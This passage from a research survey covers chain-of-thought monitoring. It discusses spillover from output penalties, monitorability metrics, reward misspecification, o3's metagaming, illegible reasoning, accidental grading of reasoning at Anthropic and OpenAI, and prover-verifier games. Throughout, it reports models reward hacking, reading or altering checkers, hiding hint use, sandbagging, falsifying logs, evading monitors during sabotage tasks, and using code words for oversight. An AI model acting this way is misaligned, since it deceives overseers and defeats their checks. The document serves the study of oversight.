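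The training formula contains both effects. In REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, one attempt changes the parameters in proportion to

(r_task + r_penalty) × (g_reasoning + g_output)

The two r terms are the reward for the task and the penalty on the output. Each g is the direction to move the parameters to make either the reasoning or the output more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term r_penalty × g_reasoning, which is the conditional effect. The term r_penalty × g_output is meant to change only the output, but it moves parameters that also produce the reasoning. This is the parametric effect.

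Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each kind of spillover. Reward targeting removes the term r_penalty × g_reasoning from the update. "Mind and face", a simplified version of a proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so changes to the output model don't change the reasoning model. This separation alone doesn't prevent conditional spillover, because training still reinforces reasoning that leads to well-scored outputs.

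### Spillover in small models

The research note describes tests of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. In some runs the word also disappeared from its reasoning.

A second task was impossible to solve honestly because the researchers had added a random number to the correct answer. The model could succeed only by reading the expected answer from the checking program or by altering that program. Penalising the phrase "ground truth" in the output almost eliminated it from the reasoning as well, although the model still read the answer from a variable with that name.

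A monitor may still work after the model stops using one phrase, since the model could describe the same act in other words. The researchers therefore penalized outputs that GPT-4.1 mini judged to mention reading the checking program. The model then mentioned it less in both the output and the reasoning. In most attempts, it read the program in the same turn in which it wrote that it couldn't. Its solve rate was also 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. This drop may have been temporary, because a single run four times as long solved 87% of tasks, more than the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, and its reasoning almost never mentioned reading the program by the end.

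Drori and colleagues then studied three settings, with ten runs of each experiment.

| Setting | What the output penalty targeted | Effect on the reasoning | Effect of both remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with its answer stored in a checking program | Mentioning the checking program | Fewer mentions of reading the answer there | No spillover, and reward stayed high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | Expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
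| Multiple-choice questions with a hint that gives the answer | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions preserved, but reward fell almost to zero |

The polynomial result is not a case of hidden misbehaviour, because a model can factor the derivative without first expanding it, and the penalty may simply have led it to use that method. Drori and colleagues accept this reading. The questions with hints are more worrying, because the model relied on the hint without mentioning it. The remedies also worked worst on these questions. Each remedy on its own kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward.

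In all three settings, the model could do the task without writing down the text that disappeared. For example, it can copy an answer from a hint without mentioning the hint. The experiments therefore don't contradict earlier findings that reasoning is hard to hide when a model has to write it out to succeed.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

To find out whether the same thing happens in large models, researchers need a measure they can apply to many tasks. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one in December 2025. In its simplest form, it multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it correctly clears:

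score = P(flag | misbehaviour) × P(no flag | no misbehaviour)

A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A low score can therefore come from either a useless monitor or a cautious one whose few flags are mostly right, so it helps to look at the two rates separately.

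OpenAI applied the measure in 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could detect from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model had cheated.

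In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. They also did better when models reasoned for longer. One exception was Scruples, a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy, where monitorability was very low.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", helped the monitor further, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about the follow-up question. Its answers were less informative, so its reasoning sometimes revealed things that it did not tell the person asking.

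OpenAI also tracked monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. This is the best evidence against general alarm, because it comes from the kind of training that produces commercial models, whereas the spillover experiments used small models and artificial penalties. OpenAI cautioned that two runs are not many and that much larger ones might turn out differently. Models may also recognise the evaluations as tests.

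eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning. In some tests designed to elicit evasion, it avoided detection while deliberately underperforming or carrying out sabotage.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitor. OpenAI saw no sign of steganography, where a model hides its reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and took this as evidence that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules.

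A model can be open about its reasoning by default and still be good at hiding it on request, so the results for Astra don't overturn those from 2025. But the Astra results do show that the earlier ones are a poor guide to what newer models could hide. Successive models also differ in size, data and other ways, so we can't attribute the decrease to reinforcement learning alone.

### Rewards that contradict the instructions

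The output penalties in the spillover experiments explicitly discouraged models from mentioning something. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether reasoning becomes uninformative without any such penalty, when the reward simply favours the wrong behaviour. They trained two copies of each model on the same prompts. The control copy received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a faulty reward. They did this for three tasks:

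- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, which the model's responses had exceeded only about 10% of the time before training. The faulty reward paid only for responses over the limit.
- **Judging.** The model divided one point between two answers, labelled as coming from Gemini and Claude, that people had liked equally. The true reward was highest for an even split, and the faulty one for giving 0.9 to Gemini.
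- **Coding.** Each problem had ten tests. The true reward required a program to pass them all, while the faulty one paid only for programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

The models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and the chain of thought but not the output. The table averages Yan and Hewitt's results over the three models.

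| | Length | Judging | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate with the true reward | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Hack rate with the faulty reward | 100% | 98% | 62% |
| Monitorability score | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Across all tasks, the average hack rate was 0.87 with the faulty reward and 0.05 with the true one. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Its score in the table, which measures how well it identified the reward used to train the model, averaged 0.17. The simple formula gives about the same score for a monitor that catches 18% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones (0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17). Such a monitor scores lower than a coin toss, mainly because it misses most hacks. Its flags are still informative, since it would flag bad cases 3.6 times as often as good ones.

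Yan and Hewitt also report a stricter score, based on whether the monitor flags the individual outputs that hack. To get full credit, the monitor needs to catch only the hacks that the faulty reward caused. For example, gpt-oss-20b hacked in 67% of its coding attempts with the faulty reward and 15% with the true one, so the faulty reward accounts for about 78% of its hacks. The stricter score averaged 0.13.

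On the length task, the models reasoned mostly about staying within the limit, but their responses could be three times the limit. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written each answer. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs of the gpt-oss models included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for mistakes. In other runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

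The stronger monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not solve the problem. It raised the average scores by about 0.1 compared with the older GPT-4.1 mini, but did not improve them on the judging task.

A further experiment suggests that some of the reasoning still influenced the output. Yan and Hewitt had the original, untrained models continue from the trained models' chains of thought. On the length task, the untrained models then exceeded the word limit in 90% of cases on average. Much of this reasoning listed a large number of topics to cover, which leads to a long response. It contained the cause of the hack, but a monitor looking for bad intentions would easily miss it.

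These rewards were unusually bad because they almost always favored breaking the instructions. Real faulty rewards usually match the developer's intent on most examples. To test whether the contradiction between reward and instructions caused the problem, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and repeated the length experiment. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23, but the score for gpt-oss-120b, which listed even more topics, rose from 0.34 to 0.51. Reasoning can therefore be uninformative even without an explicit contradiction.

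### Teaching a model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt noticed that the models mostly reasoned about whatever was in their prompts. Their remedy, reward description training, puts a description of the actual reward there. It doesn't require the developer to know in advance that the reward is faulty:

1. During an ordinary training run, the developer saves the model's outputs on 50 questions, with their rewards.
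2. Another language model reads a selection of these outputs and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer adds each description to the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. The developer trains the original model again, with the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The training step then reinforces successful attempts as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to mention the reward without being prompted.

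The descriptions were often accurate. According to one, the reward favoured Gemini's answer "regardless of response quality". After the second training run, the monitor caught 85% of hacks instead of 18%. On a 100-point scale, the stricter score rose by 24 points and the score for identifying the faulty reward rose by 42. This second score reached 0.82 on coding and 0.68 on length, but only 0.27 on judging.

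The gains differ partly because the stricter score doesn't count failed hacks as hacks. A program that fails all ten tests earns nothing from the faulty reward, so a monitor loses points for flagging the model's reasoning, even if that reasoning openly plans to write a faulty program.

However, some of the false alarms were real mistakes. The description of the true reward for judging recommended an exact tie regardless of the quality of the answers. Models trained on that reward repeated the recommendation, and the monitor flagged them even though the reward was sound.

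The training made hacks visible but hardly reduced them. The average hack rate fell from 0.87 to 0.79, mostly because gpt-oss-120b learned to exceed the word limit only 45% of the time. A developer with an accurate description of a faulty reward would normally do better to fix the reward than to train a model whose output discloses its hacks. The second run is more useful when the developer can't fix the reward or doesn't trust the description enough to act on it.

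### Reasoning about the grader

Training on outcomes can also add warning signs to a chain of thought. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will catch a workaround. This counts as metagaming even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in a test or in real use, and even if its guesses about the grader are wrong.

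Metagaming increased during this training in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

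Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. The model talked more about being evaluated as training went on, but this did not happen in an otherwise similar version where a low score would prevent deployment.

An overseer could use such reasoning to identify good behaviour that depends on being watched. But during training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. A monitor that searches for words like "grader" or "test" would miss many of these passages, even though they look like ordinary English.

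Later training, including alignment training, had mixed effects. The table compares the model at the end of capability training with the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

| | Falsifying logs | Deliberately underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Metagaming, before | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| Metagaming, after | 2.7% | 54.5% |
| Misaligned actions, before | 95.2% | 1.7% |
| Misaligned actions, after | 0.7% | 10.8% |

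In a third test, where the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed (from 62.1% to 58.3%).

Misaligned actions nearly vanished in the logs test, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest or had recognised what the test rewards and stopped writing about it. The difference matters in real use, where a model may think that no one is checking. OpenAI confirmed metagaming there in only about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's recent coding conversations and about 0.03% of the replies in a sample from ChatGPT.

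### Text that readers can't follow

Metagaming is at least mostly readable, but outcome-based training doesn't reward readability, so it could also lead to reasoning that people can't follow at all. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models. The Chinese models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer, while Claude models were more legible. Larger models trained in the same way tended to be less legible, and legibility was worse on harder questions. Cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the model was using the strange text.

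Much of the evidence about R1 turned out to be unreliable. Because R1 is an open model, many companies run it and sell access. Jose had used one called Targon. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the experiment with the same code through another company, Novita. In both experiments, R1 attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the reasoning was.

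| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Attempts with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of Novita's reasoning looked truly illegible, and its version of R1 also answered more accurately, so Targon had probably set the model up badly. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

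Jose accepted that the set-up had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thinks the models made some use of the illegible text. It might have helped them more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would have helped more. The set-up may have affected the QwQ results less.

Automated scores are another source of doubt. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how illegible reasoning is difficult to reproduce in open models and how using a language model to detect it has limits. A language model may penalise a switch to Chinese that a bilingual reader would follow easily.

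In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reasoning and answers people would write for a prompt and those the model writes. They prove that training only on whether the answer is right puts no upper limit on drift. The reward depends on the chance of a right answer, so the reasoning can change in any way that leaves this chance unchanged. Training on example solutions does set a limit, because it penalises the model for departing from the examples.

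They also prove that limiting drift limits how much reward a model can get, and conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. The proof does not establish this, because their measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake. One model is right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Before each answer, both write exactly what a person giving that answer would write. The first model's drift is about 1.2 and the second's is about 2.1. The more accurate model has drifted further by this measure, but its reasoning is still as readable as a person's.

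Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if a model kept the human reasoning and still gave correct answers to problems people usually get wrong, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. The model could instead learn to consistently produce the correct reasoning that people manage only occasionally.

Their experiments provide some evidence that novelty matters. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using either outcome rewards or example solutions. Other small models then read part of the trained models' reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to.

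The Llama and Gemma models could solve few of the problems before training, and the reasoning they learned from outcome rewards was harder to follow, even among versions with similar accuracy. Models from other runs with the same rewards also had more trouble following it, so each run seems to have developed its own way of writing. The Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference.

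Only one model was in the familiar condition, so some other property of Qwen could explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show that outcome rewards made reasoning less readable than it was before training, because practice on human solutions may have made the other versions more readable.

### Why the large runs looked better

The studies disagree partly because they used different rewards. Yan and Hewitt's models earned nearly all of their reward by breaking the instructions, whereas OpenAI observed very little successful reward hacking in the o3 training run where metagaming increased. If most rewarded attempts are honest, training rarely reinforces hacks, so it has few chances to reinforce reasoning that doesn't mention them.

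How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on how much reasoning the task requires. A model can write too much, favour Gemini or copy a hint without working anything out in text. OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor fits this pattern, as does its view that Astra's evasion may be mostly limited to tasks needing little reasoning. But fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more work without it.

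Finally, the evaluations measure different things. Many of them, including some of OpenAI's, insert a hint into the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that the model used it. Yan and Hewitt point out that a monitor can succeed at this by matching the hint to its mention in the reasoning. In their experiments, both copies of a model received the same prompts, which contained no sign that one copy had learned to cheat. A model's reasoning could therefore keep mentioning hints, and the model could keep scoring well on such tests, even if the reasoning omitted a hack learned in training. Again, detecting this omission requires training tasks in which a separate check records every hack.

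## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

Feedback spillover can change a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their graders had been reading models' reasoning, mostly because of technical errors. These errors affected commercial models, so the question of how much damage a little grading does now extends beyond small experiments. The companies count exposure in episodes, also called trajectories, which are single attempts at a task during reinforcement learning.

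### Three exposures at Anthropic

The first case concerned Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot report on the model's risks in October 2025, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of the report. Redwood Research later discussed the case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Redwood attributes the exposure to unclear priorities, because Anthropic does not seem to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such training.

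By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying to keep its graders from seeing the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in February, discloses that a technical error let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Reasoning about such a request is likely to mention harm, which a grader could penalise.

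On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. In about 8% of that model's episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was confined to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

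Reasoning that is visible to a grader doesn't always affect the reward. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. But Anthropic says that in some cases preference models also had access to the reasoning, and they could easily give a lower rating to an attempt whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

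### What may have changed in Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's tests did find that newer Claude models reveal less in their reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a weaker monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning, a higher rate than earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts that contained long reasoning, compared with close to zero for its predecessors.

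In February, Anthropic suggested two possible reasons for the change in Opus 4.6. First, the model's training began with imitating reasoning written by earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Second, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its replies to users, so rewards for pleasant replies could have affected its private reasoning too. The error Anthropic disclosed in April is a third possible reason, and Anthropic has published no experiment that separates the effects of the three.

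Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in its choice of words. It trained one copy of the base model on Opus 4.6's reasoning about mathematics and another on paraphrases of that reasoning. The copies performed about equally well, so the exact wording was probably not carrying a hidden message. However, a model that left its side task out of its reasoning would also pass this test.

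Outsiders assessed Opus 4.6 without knowing about the larger error. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged their reasoning to look a particular way. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also recommended a deeper investigation of obfuscated misaligned reasoning. In April, Anthropic repeated its sentence about training but added the word "generally". The April disclosure made the investigation that METR had recommended more pressing.

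### Redwood's criticism and its concession

Redwood objects more to Anthropic repeating the mistake than to the damage it did. Anthropic had already found one technical error in the training of Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that the company should then have changed its procedures to keep it from happening again. Redwood's guess, which it calls wild speculation, is that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

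Redwood worries more about later models, because developers plan to rely on safety tests to decide when a model is too dangerous to use, and those tests are informative only if training has not targeted them by mistake. As AI systems do more of the development work, people will also have less time to check it. Anthropic, which partly agrees, wrote in April that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes posed no significant safety risk at current capability levels, but showed a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

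Redwood concedes that Anthropic's argument for the safety of its models relied little on reasoning traces, so keeping them informative was not a top priority. Redwood also does not regard these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The February report supports the first point. In it, Anthropic called monitoring reasoning an unreliable way to detect harmful intent, because studies had found many cases in which models left out unflattering information. Anthropic claimed only that a model cannot reason step by step about something it never writes down, which limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be.

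Still, the reasoning matters to one part of Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that a model with consistently bad aims would probably let them slip during testing, because current models are poor at keeping secrets, including in their chain of thought. It accepts that the 8% error may have made the model better at keeping secrets. Anthropic measured that ability after training and found it still low, which limits the problem. But the secret in those tests was written in the prompt, and Anthropic notes that this may make it harder to keep than an aim acquired in training.

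### OpenAI's graders

In its criticism of Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then disclosed a similar error. It had built a system that automatically detects when graders can see the reasoning, and a scan of earlier training runs found several affected models. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The graders were language models that read a transcript and scored it, so anything in the reasoning could affect the score.

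OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood, whose assessment is *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, OpenAI had two main reasons to think that little harm was done:

- **The graders' scores barely changed.** Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two of the latter agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
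- **Monitorability held steady.** OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI. He estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. This is different from an 80% chance that no harm was done. For example, if news of the error had raised his estimate of some risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would lower it to 1.2%.

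He also thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training taught these models not to mention power-seeking aims or other worrying things in their reasoning. He doesn't think this would make the current models much more dangerous. But developers could miss evidence of misalignment, and later models that learn from these models' outputs could inherit the problem.

### How a rare sign can disappear unnoticed

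The reviewer's main example is an admission that a model makes only occasionally. Suppose that in 0.1% of the trajectories with the affected grader, the model writes that it wants power for some misaligned purpose. The grader gives those trajectories a worse score and treats all others as it would have done without seeing the reasoning. As a share of all trajectories, the penalised ones are

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

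or 15 in every million. (The review misprints the result as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.)

Even such a small fraction can amount to many examples, because the training runs are enormous. OpenAI does not publish their size, but the reviewer supposes that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. If an average trajectory had 10,000 tokens, there would have been a billion trajectories, and about 15,000 of them would have contained a penalised admission. That might well be enough for a model to learn to stop making such admissions.

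OpenAI's two main measurements would probably miss this. The reviewer suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts, neither of which sees the reasoning, might disagree 3% of the time. Penalising the admission would change only 0.1% of the scores, so disagreement might rise from 3% to 3.1%. Distinguishing those two rates would take more than 200,000 comparisons of each kind.

The monitorability score would not show the change, for a different reason. It depends on whether a monitor can detect other things, such as the model using a hint or cheating on a coding task, and the model could keep describing those as openly as before. Even an average that included the admissions would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point if they stopped. Counting admissions directly would require a large sample, because a model that still made them at the old rate would make none in 1,000 attempts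 about 37% of the time.

A sign this rare can still be valuable. An overseer who reads a few transcripts with clear statements that a model wants power has reason to investigate the model, even if a million other transcripts look normal. The average gives each of those few transcripts no more weight than any other.

OpenAI may have evidence against this scenario. Its staff told the reviewer that they thought it unlikely but could not share their reasons. The staff, or models that search transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough to notice a stated desire for power in one trajectory out of a thousand. The reviewer is less sure that they would have noticed the loss of a milder sign.

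In this scenario, if the model later tried to do something harmful, overseers would probably still see the attempt in its reasoning. But they would lose early evidence about its aims, and with it the chance to correct those aims before the model acts.

### How much grading does damage

A grader could also weakly affect many kinds of reasoning. In the reviewer's second example, the grader ignores the reasoning 99% of the time and otherwise changes its score by one point out of ten. He expects that the monitorability score would probably show any serious damage from such diffuse pressure.

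Judging either case requires knowing how much weak pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. The reviewer assumes that the effect is proportional to both the number of trajectories and the influence of the reasoning on the reward. This is an estimate, though he knows of no strong evidence against it. If that influence is one ten-thousandth of the normal variation in reward, a billion trajectories would have about the same effect as 100,000 in which the reasoning determined the whole reward. He thinks even 100,000 such trajectories may exceed the amount of training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines.

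OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning for particular properties, such as sounding more confident, and found that various amounts of training did not change those properties. In all but one experiment, it graded more samples than it had for any of the released models. The reviewer finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested. But a model might learn to drop an occasional remark about its aims much faster than it learns a new tone, and he would like OpenAI to test something closer to that.

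How reassuring this is depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer considers the company's conclusion very reasonable if the undisclosed details favour it, but finds the case "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI answered his most important questions by adding information before publication, which is some evidence against that assumption.

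He also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. Spillover from graded outputs and imitation of earlier models' text may well have affected these models' reasoning more than a grader used in 1.5% of trajectories. Redwood makes a similar guess about Anthropic. It believes that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, and that training is largely responsible, but mainly because Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its replies. A company could therefore eliminate accidental grading and still end up with uninformative reasoning.

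### A further disclosure in August 2026

Anthropic reported more exposure in its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The investment platform Webull gives the figure as 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share a figure because they are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's system card for them. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

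The 2.7% is a lower bound, so exposure may not have fallen from the 8% of Mythos Preview. A target of 0.1% would also have missed the first error in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% but was concentrated late in training and on sensitive requests. A limit on total exposure is useful mainly if the developer also checks where the remaining exposure occurs.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. But he points out that the report's argument that models have limited ability to act covertly depends on the assumption that overseers detect misalignment mainly through reasoning traces. If so, Redwood's concession that Anthropic relied little on those traces applies less to the newer report.

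### Testing whether a grader uses the reasoning

The simplest check is to read exactly what the grader receives. Redwood suggests that auditing 100 random samples would probably have revealed the 8% error, provided the auditor knew graders were not supposed to see the reasoning. The table shows how well such an audit works for different shares of exposed episodes, assuming the auditor recognises every one in the sample.

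| Case | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% (lower bound) | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's new target | 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| First error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% (upper bound) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Random auditing works well for the large errors and poorly for the small ones. Redwood therefore suggests directing some of the auditing at especially influential parts of training, such as the end. A developer also needs a representative set of training tasks to sample from, and may not have one until it has trained the first model on those tasks.

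Redwood's other check can run automatically on far more episodes. A developer alters the chain of thought in a finished trajectory, leaves the actions and answer unchanged, and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes, the grader is using the reasoning. Some graders' scores vary slightly for the same text, so the developer should first score the unaltered trajectory several times, then look for changes larger than that variation.

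This comparison is also more sensitive than OpenAI's comparison of graders because it keeps the prompt, the grader and the answer the same. Two graders with different prompts disagree for many reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

The result depends on what the developer changes. Replacing one harmless paragraph with another could leave the score the same even if the grader would penalise a confession. To test for the reviewer's rare admission, a developer could add it to a thousand ordinary trajectories and see whether their scores fall. The developer would not have to wait for the model to make a statement that it makes once in a thousand attempts, or that it has already learned to leave out.

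A fall in the scores would show that the grader penalises the admission, but not whether the model has learned to suppress it. To find out, the developer would have to train the model again without the exposure and compare how often each version makes the admission.

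## Rewarding models for being easy to check

The graders in these accidents could have penalised models for revealing too much. Some researchers have deliberately done the opposite during training, rewarding models for solutions that a weaker model can check, honest reports on their own conduct, and reasoning that lets an observer predict their behaviour.

With each method, a model may learn to look checkable, candid or predictable without being so. As with the Brier score, how well the method prevents this depends on what the grader can compare the text with.

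### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

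In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

The prover-verifier game is meant to prevent this. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince a verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller model, pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, that scores how likely a solution is to be correct.

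Each round of training has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier. Suppose an incorrect solution scores 2 points above the average for its problem. The sneaky prover gains 2 points for it, and the helpful prover loses 2. Any solution that scores no better than average earns −1 in either role.

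The sneaky prover's most convincing mistakes then become training examples for the next verifier, so the same trick stops working.

After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. But the game improved the model's accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. The tax may be smaller than this, because OpenAI could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read. The team knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

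### What the answer key leaves out

The sneaky prover makes the game harder to exploit because it keeps searching for wrong solutions that look right, which the answer key then identifies as wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, regardless of whether its answer was correct. People then became no better at judging the prover's solutions over three rounds.

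That result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, even though the verifiers were becoming harder to fool. If this finding holds, the game also trains a model to mislead people, and that model differs from the helpful one only in its prompt.

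The answer key covers only the final number, so a solution that gets it right through a faulty step counts as correct, and the verifier doesn't learn to reject it. The verifier is also an imperfect substitute for a human reader. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of its usual size, and the prover produced weak, rambling solutions.

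Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the chain of thought alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. They first trained a solver to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a verifier without changing the answer.

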